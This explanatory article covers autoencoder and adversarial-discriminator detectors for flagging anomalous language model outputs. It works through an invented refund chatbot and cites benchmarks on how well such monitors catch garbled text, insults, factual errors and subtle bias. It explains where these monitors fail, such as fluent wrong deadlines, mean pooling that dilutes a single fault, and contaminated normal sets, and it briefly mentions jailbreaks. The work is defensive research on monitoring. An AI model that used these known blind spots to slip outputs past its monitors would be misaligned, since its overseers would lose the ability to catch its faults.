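# Autoencoders and adversarial generative models as detectors of anomalous language model outputs

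## What it means to flag an abnormal output

Anomaly detection looks for observations unlike the rest, such as fraudulent card payments or damaged parts in a factory. For a language model, an anomaly detector scores each output by how far it departs from the model's usual output, and flags it if the score is too high. Two kinds of neural network can produce this score, the autoencoder and the discriminator of an adversarial pair. Both can learn from ordinary outputs alone, without examples of failure.

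Suppose a retailer runs a language model that answers customers' questions about refunds. Nearly all of its answers follow the same pattern of thanking the customer, stating the return deadline (14 days for electronics, 30 for clothing) and explaining how the money will be refunded. One afternoon, three answers go wrong. One turns into stray symbols and half-words. Another tells a customer that she is too stupid to read a receipt. The third is polite and well-spelt, but tells a man he has 30 days to return his headphones when he has 14.

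The retailer is invented, but all three failures resemble real incidents. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a misconfiguration on the company's servers in August 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Fortune (2024) reported that a support chatbot at the parcel firm DPD swore at a customer, which the company blamed on an error after a system update. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) reports that the customer had asked the chatbot to swear, so the incident only loosely resembles an unprovoked insult.

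The wrong deadline most closely matches a real case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had politely but falsely told a bereaved passenger that customers could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline did not accept applications after travel, and the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

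### Unusual, wrong and unfair

The garbled text and the insult are unlike anything else in the retailer's records. The headphones answer is common, since hundreds of people who had bought shirts received the same sentence about 30 days. It is wrong because of the retailer's policy on electronics, which is not in the text. A detector trained only on outputs measures how much an answer differs from other outputs, and it has no facts against which to check whether the answer is correct.

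An output can also be unusual without being wrong. Suppose a retailer's model correctly explains how to return an order whose buyer has since died. The retailer may see such an answer twice a year, so a detector may well flag it, though there is nothing to fix. Research benchmarks contain many harmless anomalies like this. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests text anomaly detectors on collections of documents sorted by category, with one category labelled anomalous. In one set of news stories that category is "World", and one of the sample anomalies is a routine report that US stocks would probably open higher. A detector that flags this report is scored as correct, even though it has found no fault in the story.

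Unfairness is a separate matter because it may appear only when outputs are compared. Suppose every letter is polite and accurate, but among customers who missed the deadline, the model offers a voucher to 40% of those with English-sounding surnames and 25% of everyone else.

Researchers have long distinguished the unusual from the wrong, at least in principle. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) posed two problems: predicting whether a classifier will get an example wrong, and detecting whether the example comes from a different source than the training data. They found that the probability a classifier gives to its top answer helps with both, so unusual examples and errors can overlap in practice. But that probability came from the classifier that was making the mistakes, and a detector that sees only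 the finished refund letter has no such measure of the language model's confidence.

### The normal set, the score and the threshold

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Anyone using that definition has to decide what is normal and how much deviation is considerable.

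The *normal set* is the collection of outputs that a detector learns from and treats as typical, for instance 50,000 past refund answers. An *anomaly score* is a number that rises the further an output departs from the normal set. Ruff and colleagues put this in terms of probability. If p(x) is the probability density of a text x under normal behaviour, then −log p(x) can serve as an anomaly score, because it rises as the text gets rarer. Nobody knows p for refund answers, so practical detectors compute a substitute meant to rank texts in much the same order.

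The *threshold* is the score above which the system raises an alarm. A common way to set it is to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, say 5%, and place the threshold so that 95% of normal outputs score below it. This requires no examples of anomalous outputs. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer anomalies but flags more normal outputs for staff to review.

The scheme relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, that normal data fill a small, bounded part of the space of possible data. Refund letters fit this assumption well, but the outputs of an assistant that writes poems, code and tenancy agreements fit it much less well, because almost any text might be normal.

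### Why learn from normal examples alone

A *one-class detector* learns from normal examples only. This is useful because there are often too few bad outputs to label and train an ordinary classifier on. The retailer's logs, for instance, might hold only four insults from a whole year. Ruff and colleagues add that anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so even a large set of labelled anomalies rarely represents the rest. A classifier trained on insults would not learn from them how to recognise garbled text.

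*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for harmful content. A classifier trained on known unsafe examples can miss new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had labelled. A one-class detector does not rely on a list of known harms, which can become outdated.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and treat safety itself as a matter of typicality. Their system learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags anything that differs markedly from them as a possible threat. They argue that an attack must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for many attacks, in which someone tries to push the model away from its ordinary use. But it gives no reason to expect the system to flag the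 headphones answer, which came from an ordinary question and took an ordinary form.

### The two detectors and what they read

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The code is too short to hold everything, so during training the network has to learn to encode the regularities that its inputs share. A network trained on 50,000 refund letters rebuilds refund letters well, but those regularities help little with a string of broken symbols, so the rebuilt version differs greatly from the original. The distance between the input and its rebuilt version, called the *reconstruction error*, serves as the anomaly score. A variant, the *sparse autoencoder*, has a long code in which only a few entries are active for any one input.

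The adversarial design trains two networks against each other. The *generator* produces samples, and the *discriminator* learns to distinguish them from real data, which here means normal outputs. As the discriminator learns to reject crude fakes, the generator learns to make better ones, and the discriminator must then detect finer differences. After training, an engineer can set the generator aside and run the discriminator on new outputs. The less likely it rates an output to be from the normal set, the higher the anomaly score. However, the discriminator's only examples of abnormal output during training were the generator's fakes, and a real failure may resemble none of them.

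Both networks take a list of numbers as input, not words. One of the two usual sources is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. A language model computes it, often a separate model used only for this purpose. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Li and colleagues compared embeddings of 768 and 3,072 numbers, and Ganguly and colleagues used three embedding models side by side. Anyone who has the finished text can compute an embedding. But an embedding is a summary, so two letters that differ in one word, such as "headphones" instead of "shirt", will usually have similar embeddings.

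*Activations* are the numbers inside a language model while it processes or writes a text. Chen and colleagues record them at a single layer, in the middle or later part of the network, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the model's response. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which a customer who rents a model over the internet normally lacks. But activations may contain information that the text does not show. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that they carry signals about factual accuracy and the model's uncertainty.

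### Two ways to grade a detector

To test a detector, people first decide which outputs it should catch and label those as anomalies, whether or not they look odd. Here are ten refund answers with invented scores, highest first.

| Anomaly score | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Garbled text | Anomaly |
| 0.60 | Correct answer about a dead customer's order | Normal |
| 0.55 | Insult | Anomaly |
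| 0.22 | Routine answer | Normal |
| 0.18 | Routine answer | Normal |
| 0.15 | Routine answer | Normal |
| 0.14 | Wrong deadline for headphones | Anomaly |
| 0.12 | Routine answer | Normal |
| 0.10 | Routine answer | Normal |
| 0.08 | Routine answer | Normal |

*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Three anomalies and seven normal answers make 21 pairs. The garbled text scores higher than all seven normal answers, the insult higher than six and the wrong deadline higher than three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. It would be 13/14, or 0.93, for the garbled text and the insult alone, but 3/7, or 0.43, for the wrong deadline alone, which is slightly worse than guessing. A detector's AUROC can therefore depend on the mix of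 anomalies in the test.

The *catch rate at 5% false alarms* is the share of anomalies that the detector flags when it also flags 5% of normal outputs. With only seven normal answers, a single false alarm is 14%, so none are allowed here. The threshold must therefore be just above 0.60, and only the garbled text, one of the three anomalies, scores higher. Catching the headphones answer would require a threshold below 0.14, which would also flag four of the seven normal answers.

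Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different catch rates, and the catch rate is what the person reading the alarms will notice. On the model LLaMA3 8B, the best one-class detector that Chen and colleagues tried had an AUROC of 0.937, averaged over three kinds of unsafe content, and a catch rate of 45.7% at 5% false alarms. For comparison, they trained a *supervised probe*, a small classifier that learns from the activations of examples labelled good or bad. It reached 0.972 and 90.5%. The one-class detector's AUROC was only 0.035 lower, but its catch rate was about half the probe's.

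The problem is worse when bad answers are rare, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is a poor measure when one class is much rarer than the other. If ten answers in 10,000 are bad, a detector with those one-class figures flags four or five of them along with about 500 good ones.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of adding two collections of harmless text that the detector had never seen. The detector still responded to novelty, but much of the novel text was now harmless, so its AUROC on LLaMA3 8B fell to 0.712. On the smallest of their six models, the AUROC was 0.265, which means that an unsafe output usually scored lower than a harmless one.

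### Two hard targets

A *factual error* is a false statement in an output. Many papers call it a hallucination, but that word often covers more. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses it for fluent text that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support, which would include a true claim without a source. Fluency makes these errors hard for an anomaly detector to catch. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for one co-author's birthday and got three different wrong dates, each in the form of a correct answer. They explain that a classifier can learn to separate misspelt sentences from correct ones, but that false birthdays have no pattern to learn, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones of the same form.

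The headphones answer is slightly easier to flag than a birthday. Ruff and colleagues would class it as a contextual anomaly, a value that is normal in general but abnormal in its setting, like a mean daily temperature below freezing in the Amazon rainforest. A detector given both the question and the answer might learn to associate 30 days with clothing and 14 with electronics, but it couldn't account for a policy change the retailer made this morning.

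*Subtle bias* is a difference in how a model treats groups that shows across many outputs but not in any single one. A racial slur is biased but not subtle, and a detector may catch it for the same reason it catches the insult. The vouchers are a case of subtle bias, and the closest category in Ruff and colleagues' scheme is the group anomaly, a set of related items that is abnormal as a set even if each item would pass on its own. A detector that scores one letter at a time does not evaluate the set. And if the retailer built its normal set from the model's own past letters, the gap between 40% and 25% is already part of what the detector learned as typical.

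## Choosing the normal outputs and how to represent them

Before the retailer can train a detector, it has to choose which texts to treat as normal and how to turn each text into numbers. If the normal set contains a fault, or the fault barely changes the numbers, a better network is unlikely to detect it.

### Candidates for the normal set

The model's own past output is the easiest normal set to collect. The retailer has plenty of it, it needs no labels, and it resembles the text the detector will score in use. A detector trained on it is sensitive to change, so scores rise if a server fault puts stray characters into today's letters or an update makes the model curt. Errors that were already common in the past output do not raise the scores. If the model has wrongly told headphone buyers for a year that they have 30 days to return them, that statement is part of the normal set, and the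 correct answer may score high once somebody fixes the mistake.

The retailer could instead keep only outputs that a person or a safety classifier has judged safe. Without insults in the set, the detector never learns to treat them as typical, so it becomes more sensitive to harmful content, but also to anything else missing from the set, including harmless new topics. Outputs with the wrong deadline stay in the set because a safety reviewer has no reason to remove them.

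A stricter option is to keep only letters that staff have checked against the returns policy and found correct. The training data then no longer pairs "headphones" with "30 days", which helps the detector flag that error if its input represents the combination clearly enough. However, checking 50,000 letters at one minute each takes 833 hours, and a policy change can immediately make some of the checked letters wrong.

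The last candidate is human-written text, such as the letters that staff sent before the retailer had a model. A detector trained on those letters responds to any difference between the model's writing and the staff's, which may be mostly length, punctuation and stock phrases. The detector will score only the model's outputs, so all of them might score fairly high, and a wrong deadline would raise the score only a little.

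### Machine text as the normal class

Human writing may also be too varied to serve as a normal class. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, which addresses a different task, distinguishing machine-written text from human-written text. Classifiers for this task are usually trained on examples of both. Zeng and colleagues object that every author, genre and field has its own patterns, so no sample of human writing covers the rest. Text from a limited family of language models is more uniform, so they treat machine text as the normal class and label text far from it as human.

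To support this, they measured the average cosine distance between embeddings, which is small when two embeddings point in similar directions. On DeepFake, a collection of human and machine texts, the average distance was 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts, and 1.60 between a human and a machine text. On RAID, a collection that includes machine texts disguised by paraphrasing or misspelling, it was 0.19 between two machine texts, 0.87 between two human texts, and 0.79 between a human and a machine text, so human texts were further from each other than from machine texts. The embedding model was trained contrastively, which pulls the embeddings of some texts together and pushes others apart, so these distances may partly reflect that training.

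They also prove a theorem about classifiers trained on both classes. Let q be the share of human texts, and let D be the chi-squared divergence between the human texts in the training data and human texts in general, which grows as the two differ more. If D is large, then for any Δ there is a classifier whose loss on the training data is within Δ of the best possible, but whose loss in the real world exceeds the best possible by more than 0.9 × q × (D + 1) × Δ. With q = 0.5 and D = 99, that is more than 45 times Δ. A classifier can therefore do well in training and still fail badly in the real world. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such a classifier, so the case for treating machine text as normal depends on the experiments.

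Zeng and colleagues tried three detectors, none of which was an autoencoder or a discriminator. All three took as input vectors from RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained further for the task.

- DeepSVDD moves the vectors of machine texts towards a centre c by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖², where φ(x) is the vector of text x. The distance from c is the anomaly score.
- HRN trains a single output to be close to 1 for machine text, with a penalty that stops it from reacting too strongly to small changes in the input.
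- The energy-based method trains a classifier to name the language model that wrote a text. If fᵢ(x) is the classifier's raw score for model i, the energy is −log Σ exp fᵢ(x), which is low when at least one model gets a high score.

These detectors train on human texts as well as machine texts, so they are not strictly one-class. A contrastive term pushes the human texts away from the machine texts, and the energy-based method also trains the human texts to have high energy.

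On the DeepFake dataset, which has 332,000 training texts and 57,000 test texts and covers 27 language models, DeepSVDD reached an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.890 for an ordinary two-class output layer. At a threshold that recognised 95% of one class, DeepSVDD mislabelled 8.9% of the other, while the two-class layer mislabelled 75.8%. On subject areas missing from the training data, DeepSVDD scored 0.979 and DeTeCtive, the strongest earlier detector trained on both classes in the comparison, scored 0.765. On RAID, DeepSVDD's AUROC was still 0.947, but its error at the 95% threshold rose to 38.3%. The size of its lead over DeTeCtive there is uncertain because the paper gives DeTeCtive's AUROC as 0.851 in a table and 0.893 in the text.

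The modeller therefore chooses which class counts as normal, and the same text can be typical under one choice and an outlier under the other. If the retailer ran this detector on its refund letters, the detector would probably classify letters with the right deadline and letters with the wrong one as typical machine text, and it would be correct about both.

Human writing can still be compact when it comes from a narrow source. *TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) used emails from two Enron employees as the normal set and emails from accounts that had sent only one email as anomalies. An autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.987 with the best embedding for that task. Letters about refunds from a dozen clerks might also be compact enough.

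### When bad outputs slip into the set

Any set taken from real logs will contain some faulty outputs. A few unrelated faults probably do little harm, since learning to reconstruct five different garbled letters among 50,000 barely lowers an autoencoder's training error. Learning to reconstruct 500 letters with the same wrong deadline lowers it more, because the error is a repeated pattern.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *TAD-Bench*. They tested eight detectors with eight embedding models on six text collections, and fitted the detectors on data that still contained the anomalies, about 3% of the texts. Li and colleagues fitted theirs on normal texts only. Both teams used a collection of 3,432 ordinary emails and 146 spam emails, and both tried the same OpenAI embedding model with the local outlier factor (LOF), a detector that flags a text if the region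 around it is sparser than the regions around its neighbours. On the emails, LOF had an AUROC of 0.93 with clean training data and 0.40 with the spam left in. On spam text messages, the figures were 0.79 and 0.47.

Cao and colleagues found that spam embeddings form tight clusters, which may explain why some detectors miss spam. A spam email's nearest neighbours are other spam emails, so its surroundings are as crowded as a normal email's. A detector that scores each text by its distance to its nearest neighbours did even worse on the text messages, at 0.17, far below guessing. Other detectors worked well. For example, ECOD, which checks whether each number in an embedding is unusually high or low, reached 0.95 on the emails.

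The two teams also cleaned and split their texts differently, so this comparison is not controlled. Cao and colleagues did not test an autoencoder either, so it is still unknown how much contamination one tolerates on such texts.

Contamination also raises the threshold. Suppose the retailer sets it so that 5% of 10,000 supposedly normal letters score above it, but 200 of the 10,000 are bad and get the highest scores. Only 300 good letters then score above the threshold, which is 3.1% of the 9,800 good ones instead of the intended 5%. Some faults that a threshold set on clean letters would have caught will pass. Reading a random sample helps the retailer judge this risk. If 300 randomly chosen letters contain no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1%.

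Strict checking can leave too few letters to train on. *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether synthetic text could fill such a gap. GPT-4o generated groups of keywords, then wrote one normal example for each group. Averaged over five collections, the autoencoder's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.74, about the same as with the full set of real texts. LOF's score fell from 0.70 to 0.62, and that of SO-GAAL, a detector with a generator and a discriminator, fell from 0.43 to 0.34. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added variety blurred the densities that LOF compares and made the adversarial training unstable, but they did not test either explanation. A model writing synthetic refund letters could also get the policy wrong.

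### Words or embeddings

A detector can read the tokens of an answer directly. Each token is only an entry number in a vocabulary, so the network has to learn from the normal set how words fit together. DATE, which Li and colleagues tested along with other detectors, does this by learning to spot words that someone has swapped for others. On spam text messages, DATE had an AUROC of 0.94, while the best detector using embeddings had 0.79. On news stories from an unfamiliar category, DATE had 0.81 and the best embedding detector had 0.92. The spam messages contain phone numbers, codes and odd formatting, which a token-level detector detects easily, whereas the news stories use ordinary words for a different subject. For the retailer, reading tokens would probably work best for detecting the garbled letter.

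Most research on text anomalies uses embeddings, and Xiao and Fan ran the broadest comparison. They built 12 test sets from eight collections of news, film reviews, emails, phone messages, paper abstracts and encyclopaedia entries. For each set they computed 33 versions of the embeddings and ran ten detectors on each. The table shows average AUROCs for some of these detectors. The last column shows the average of Li and colleagues' results on eight collections with OpenAI's larger embedding model.

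| Detector | What raises the score | Xiao and Fan, best embedding for each set | Xiao and Fan, average over embeddings | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the third-nearest normal text | 0.91 | 0.78 | not tested |
| LOF | Emptier surroundings than the neighbours have | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Principal component analysis | Error after a purely linear compression | 0.86 | 0.72 | not tested |
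| DeepSVDD | Distance from a learned centre | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| LUNAR | Output of a small network that reads distances to neighbours | not tested | not tested | 0.86 |
| SO-GAAL | Output of a discriminator | not tested | not tested | 0.50 |

Xiao and Fan conclude that deep detectors, including the autoencoder, have no advantage over simple ones on embeddings from large language models. Their results with the best embeddings support this, since measuring the distance to a neighbour slightly beats the autoencoder and needs no training. But they picked those embeddings by their results on labelled anomalies, which the retailer does not have. Averaged over all the embeddings, the autoencoder comes first by a very small margin. In Li and colleagues' results, LOF beat the autoencoder on all eight collections. A few figures in their table are identical for different detectors, which may be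 copying errors, so small gaps there are weak evidence.

The choice of embedding matters more than these differences between detectors. Going from an average embedding to the best one adds about 0.11 to the autoencoder's AUROC, while replacing the autoencoder with nearest neighbours adds at most 0.02. A larger language model does not always produce better embeddings. Xiao and Fan tested embeddings from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 after two kinds of extra training. When it was trained to fill in hidden words, its embeddings gave an average AUROC of 0.63 across all ten detectors, worse than the 0.68 of BERT, a model about a twentieth of its size. Supervised contrastive training, which used labelled examples to arrange texts by meaning, produced embeddings that averaged 0.78.

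The distance between two of a model's activations does not automatically reflect how different the things they represent are, which is a reason for caution when trying to read the model's uncertainty from its activations.

### What counted as an anomaly

Most of the anomalies behind these figures are spam or documents on another subject, such as food articles among other news. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that normal and anomalous documents are clearly distinct in their collections. The texts are news, reviews and messages, not answers from a monitored language model.

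Detection is less accurate when the anomalous texts share a subject with the normal ones. In one of Xiao and Fan's tests, positive film reviews were normal and negative ones abnormal. Even with the best embedding, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.59 and nearest neighbours had 0.73. Both kinds of review discuss plots and actors, so their embeddings lie close together. The embedding of a refund letter with the wrong deadline is probably even closer to that of the correct letter.

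Two of Cao and colleagues' datasets come closer to factual error. On fake news about COVID, the best combination of embedding and detector scored 0.95, which they attribute to differences in tone and phrasing between fake and real stories. On LIAR2, another fake-news dataset, the best of 64 combinations scored 0.79, and results varied widely. They suggest that detecting these anomalies may require outside knowledge that embeddings lack. A language model's fluent errors usually don't differ from its correct outputs in tone and phrasing, so the COVID result is a poor guide to how well these methods would detect them.

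Offensive posts were harder to detect than either, with AUROCs rarely above 0.6. The insult in the refund letters should be easier to detect because the rest of that normal set is uniformly polite, while social media posts contain plenty of rough language that counts as normal.

Yang and colleagues also tested a detector that needs no set of normal texts. They gave GPT-4o the names of the normal categories and had it rate each text. It beat the best trained detector on two of five collections, with its largest lead on film reviews (0.93 against 0.74). When they also named the anomalous category, it beat the best trained detector on all five, but this requires knowing in advance what kind of anomaly to look for. Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025), in *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, found a similar split. Language models beat the alternatives at classifying texts into a common and a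 rare class, but did markedly worse at unsupervised anomaly detection.

### One vector per answer or one per token

A language model computes a vector for every token, so a text of 200 tokens yields 200 vectors. *Pooling* combines them into one. Mean pooling averages them, while end-of-sequence pooling keeps only the vector at the end of the text, which can draw on everything before it. Xiao and Fan compared the two on nine adapted versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. End-of-sequence pooling had the higher average AUROC on six of them. With one form of extra training, it scored 0.80 on LLaMA-2, compared with 0.74 for mean pooling, but with the same training on LLaMA-3 it scored 0.68, compared with 0.71.

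These tests give little evidence about whether a detector would catch a single wrong date, because an off-topic document differs from the normal set in most of its words. Suppose a letter has n tokens and a wrong date shifts one token's vector by δ. The average then shifts by δ/n, which for 200 tokens is half a percent of δ. An ordinary change, such as a longer apology, alters many vectors at once and can move the average much further. This calculation is simplified, since the date also affects the vectors of other tokens that draw on it, but mean pooling still dilutes a local fault. End-of-sequence pooling does not average, but it preserves the date only to the extent that the model carried that information forward to the final token.

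A detector can avoid this loss by scoring each token's vector separately and using the highest score for the whole letter, so that one strange token counts in full however long the letter is. Token-level autoencoders trained on truthful answers also work token by token. But each token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one normal token in 1,000 scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, about 18% of normal 200-token letters will be flagged. The detector could also miss the "30", which is a common token in refund letters, because its vector will look odd only if it encodes that 30 does not go with headphones.

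Whether the vector captures a detail such as the deadline may depend on the layer it comes from. A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers (32 in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2), and each layer changes it. Early layers tend to stay close to the words, and the last ones are geared to predicting the next token, which is one reason people who monitor activations often choose a layer in between. The text benchmarks offer little help in choosing a layer. Cao and colleagues, for instance, took the vectors of Llama and Qwen from the final layer. The retailer could run a small trial by changing the deadline in 200 correct letters and checking at which layer the altered letters most often score higher than the originals.

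## Building an autoencoder detector and reading its error

An autoencoder detector for the refund letters can take one vector per letter, such as a 768-number embedding, and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

### From a letter to a score

The *encoder* E turns a vector x of n numbers into a code z = E(x) of k numbers, and the *decoder* D turns the code back into n numbers. Training adjusts the weights of both to minimise the average squared error over the N letters in the normal set:

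L = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

After training the weights stay fixed, and the anomaly score of a new letter is

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The double bars denote a vector's length, so s(x) is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and their rebuilt versions. Some papers divide by n, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. The loss covers only normal letters, so it never penalises the network for rebuilding an abnormal letter well. The short code often makes the network rebuild abnormal letters poorly, but training does not guarantee this.

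The retailer could build its detector as follows.

1. Split the 50,000 letters at random into 40,000 for training, 5,000 for deciding when to stop and 5,000 for setting the threshold.
2. Compute a vector for every letter with the same embedding model, and subtract the average training vector from each.
3. Choose the layer sizes, for example 768, 256, 64, 256 and 768, which gives a code of 64 numbers and about 427,000 weights. The two layers of 256 use a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer is linear, because embeddings contain negative numbers.
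4. Train on small batches of letters. After each pass through the training set, measure the error on the second set, and stop once it no longer falls.
5. Score the third set and choose the threshold from those scores. Scores on the training letters would be too low, since the network has already adapted to them.
6. Embed each new letter in the same way, subtract the same average vector, compute s(x) and flag the letter if the score is above the threshold.

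*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates the method with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in most of the experiments below. The network trains on 60,000 digits and compresses each 784-pixel image to 64 numbers. The anomaly is a picture of a shoe placed among 10,000 test digits.

The score gives little help in locating the fault, because the numbers in an embedding do not correspond to particular words. A clerk who gets an alarm has to read the whole letter. With images, the error at each pixel shows where the problem is. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes an error map of a surveillance frame that highlights a vehicle and a bicycle on a pavement. For text, scoring each token separately would narrow the search.

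### The linear case

If the network has no ReLUs, the encoder and decoder are just matrices, with E(x) = W₁x and D(z) = W₂z. The network then does the same job as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first k directions gives the best linear compression to k numbers.

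Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, gives the standard argument. For any decoder W₂ with independent columns, the best encoder is W₁ = (W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹W₂ᵀ, which makes W₂W₁x the closest point to x in the space that the columns of W₂ span. Training therefore means choosing the k-dimensional space closest to the data. By Pythagoras, the squared length of x is the squared length of its reconstruction plus the squared error, so the space with the least error is the one that preserves the most variation. The first k principal components span that space.

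The columns of W₂ need not be the principal components themselves. Plaut notes that the code's numbers may be correlated and in no particular order, and that the best code of 16 numbers is not simply the first half of a code of 32. This does not affect the anomaly score, which depends only on the space. If u₁ to uₖ are the principal components, the score of a centred vector is

s(x) = ‖x‖² − (u₁·x)² − … − (uₖ·x)²

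The detector thus responds only to the directions it discards. A letter can move any distance along a retained direction without changing its score.

An autoencoder with only two layers of weights cannot achieve a lower squared error than PCA, even with a nonlinear function at the code layer. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) attributes this result to Bourlard and Kamp (1988). A deeper network can do better because it can follow a curved surface through the data.

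### Four invented letters

Suppose each letter is a vector of two numbers and the code is a single number. To keep the arithmetic short, the example doesn't subtract the average. Normal letters lie close to a line through the origin in the direction u = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The encoder computes z = u·x, the decoder returns zu, and the score is ‖x‖² − (u·x)². All four points are invented.

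| Letter | Vector x | Code | Rebuilt vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and correct | (4.1, 2.9) | 5.02 | (4.016, 3.012) | 0.0196 |
| Garbled text | (1, 4) | 3.2 | (2.56, 1.92) | 6.76 |
| Refund phrases repeated endlessly | (40, 30) | 50 | (40, 30) | 0 |
| Wrong deadline | (3.9, 3.0) | 4.92 | (3.936, 2.952) | 0.0036 |

For the routine letter, ‖x‖² is 16.81 + 8.41 = 25.22 and (u·x)² is 5.02² = 25.2004, which leaves an error of 0.0196. Like most normal letters, it is slightly off the line, so a sensible threshold has to allow for errors of that size.

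The method handles anomalies like the garbled text well. The text is far from the line, and its score is 345 times that of the routine letter, so almost any threshold would catch it.

The repetitive letter is about ten times as far from the origin as the routine one, but it scores zero because it lies exactly on the line. To flag it, the detector would also have to check the code, because 50 is far above the normal codes of around 5.

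The letter with the wrong deadline scores lower than the correct one, so any threshold that catches it also flags the correct letter. Checking the autoencoder's code does not help either, because 4.92 is an ordinary value. The two letters' vectors are almost the same, as with many letters that differ in a single word.

### How long the code should be

Now suppose the vector does record the deadline. One number is +1 for clothing and −1 for electronics, and another is +1 for a 30-day deadline and −1 for a 14-day deadline. The correct letters are encoded as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the letter that gives headphones 30 days is encoded as (−1, 1).

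With a one-number code, the network keeps only a letter's position along the diagonal through the two correct letters. It rebuilds those two exactly but rebuilds the wrong letter as (0, 0), for a score of 2. With a two-number code, it can copy the product and the deadline independently, so all three letters score 0 and the detector misses the wrong one. In a real embedding, length, tone and subject also vary. If they take up the whole code, the network drops both product and deadline, and the correct letters get the same score of 2 as the wrong one.

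A code that is too short therefore causes the detector to reject normal text. It rejects rare letters first, such as the correct answer about a dead customer's order, because learning to rebuild them does little to reduce the network's average training error. If the code is too long, the network can copy any input, and *An Introduction to Autoencoders* points out that such a network cannot detect anomalies.

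In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) tested ten code sizes, from 2 to 798 numbers, on MNIST. They treated one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. When 0 was the normal digit, the AUROC rose from 0.948 with two numbers to 0.989 with eight, fell to 0.854 with 128, and rose again to 0.954 with 256. When 2 was the normal digit, it peaked at 0.900 with four numbers and fell to 0.652 with 798. When 1 was the normal digit, it was at least 0.998 at every size.

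The retailer cannot choose the code size by the error on normal letters alone, because that error tends to keep falling as the code grows. It also needs some faulty letters, which can be artificial, like the 200 with altered deadlines from the trial of layers. It could then try several code sizes and pick one that separates the altered letters from the originals without giving high scores to rare but correct letters. This tunes the detector to faults somebody has thought of, so it is slightly less of a one-class detector than it appears.

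### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* encodes each input as a small cloud of codes instead of a single point. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw out of that range. The training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, and it rises as the means move away from 0. This pulls the codes of normal letters together around the origin. At test time, the score can be the reconstruction error alone or the whole loss, which also includes the penalty for an unusual code. The whole loss should help with the repetitive letter, because a code ten times the usual size gets a large penalty.

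In practice the gains are uneven. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) treated each MNIST digit in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. A plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.677. A variational autoencoder averaged 0.839 when scored by reconstruction error and 0.813 when scored by likelihood, which takes the code into account. With 1 as the anomaly, both of its scoring methods did worse than guessing, at 0.391 and 0.326. Yoon and colleagues point out that the real codes may not match the distribution the penalty assumes.

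### Sparse autoencoders: the residual and the features

A common way to train a sparse autoencoder is to add a penalty, λ Σ|zⱼ|, to the loss, where zⱼ are the entries of its long code and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. When the input is a language model's activations, it might have 4,096 numbers and the code 65,000, with perhaps 50 entries active (nonzero) for any one token. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study language models because many of the entries, called *features*, become active on a recognisable subject or pattern.

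One way to detect anomalies with a sparse autoencoder is to use the *residual*, x − D(E(x)), the part of the input that the active features fail to reconstruct. Its squared length is the usual anomaly score and requires no labelled anomalies. A detector can also group the activations into clusters, then compare each residual with others in the same cluster.

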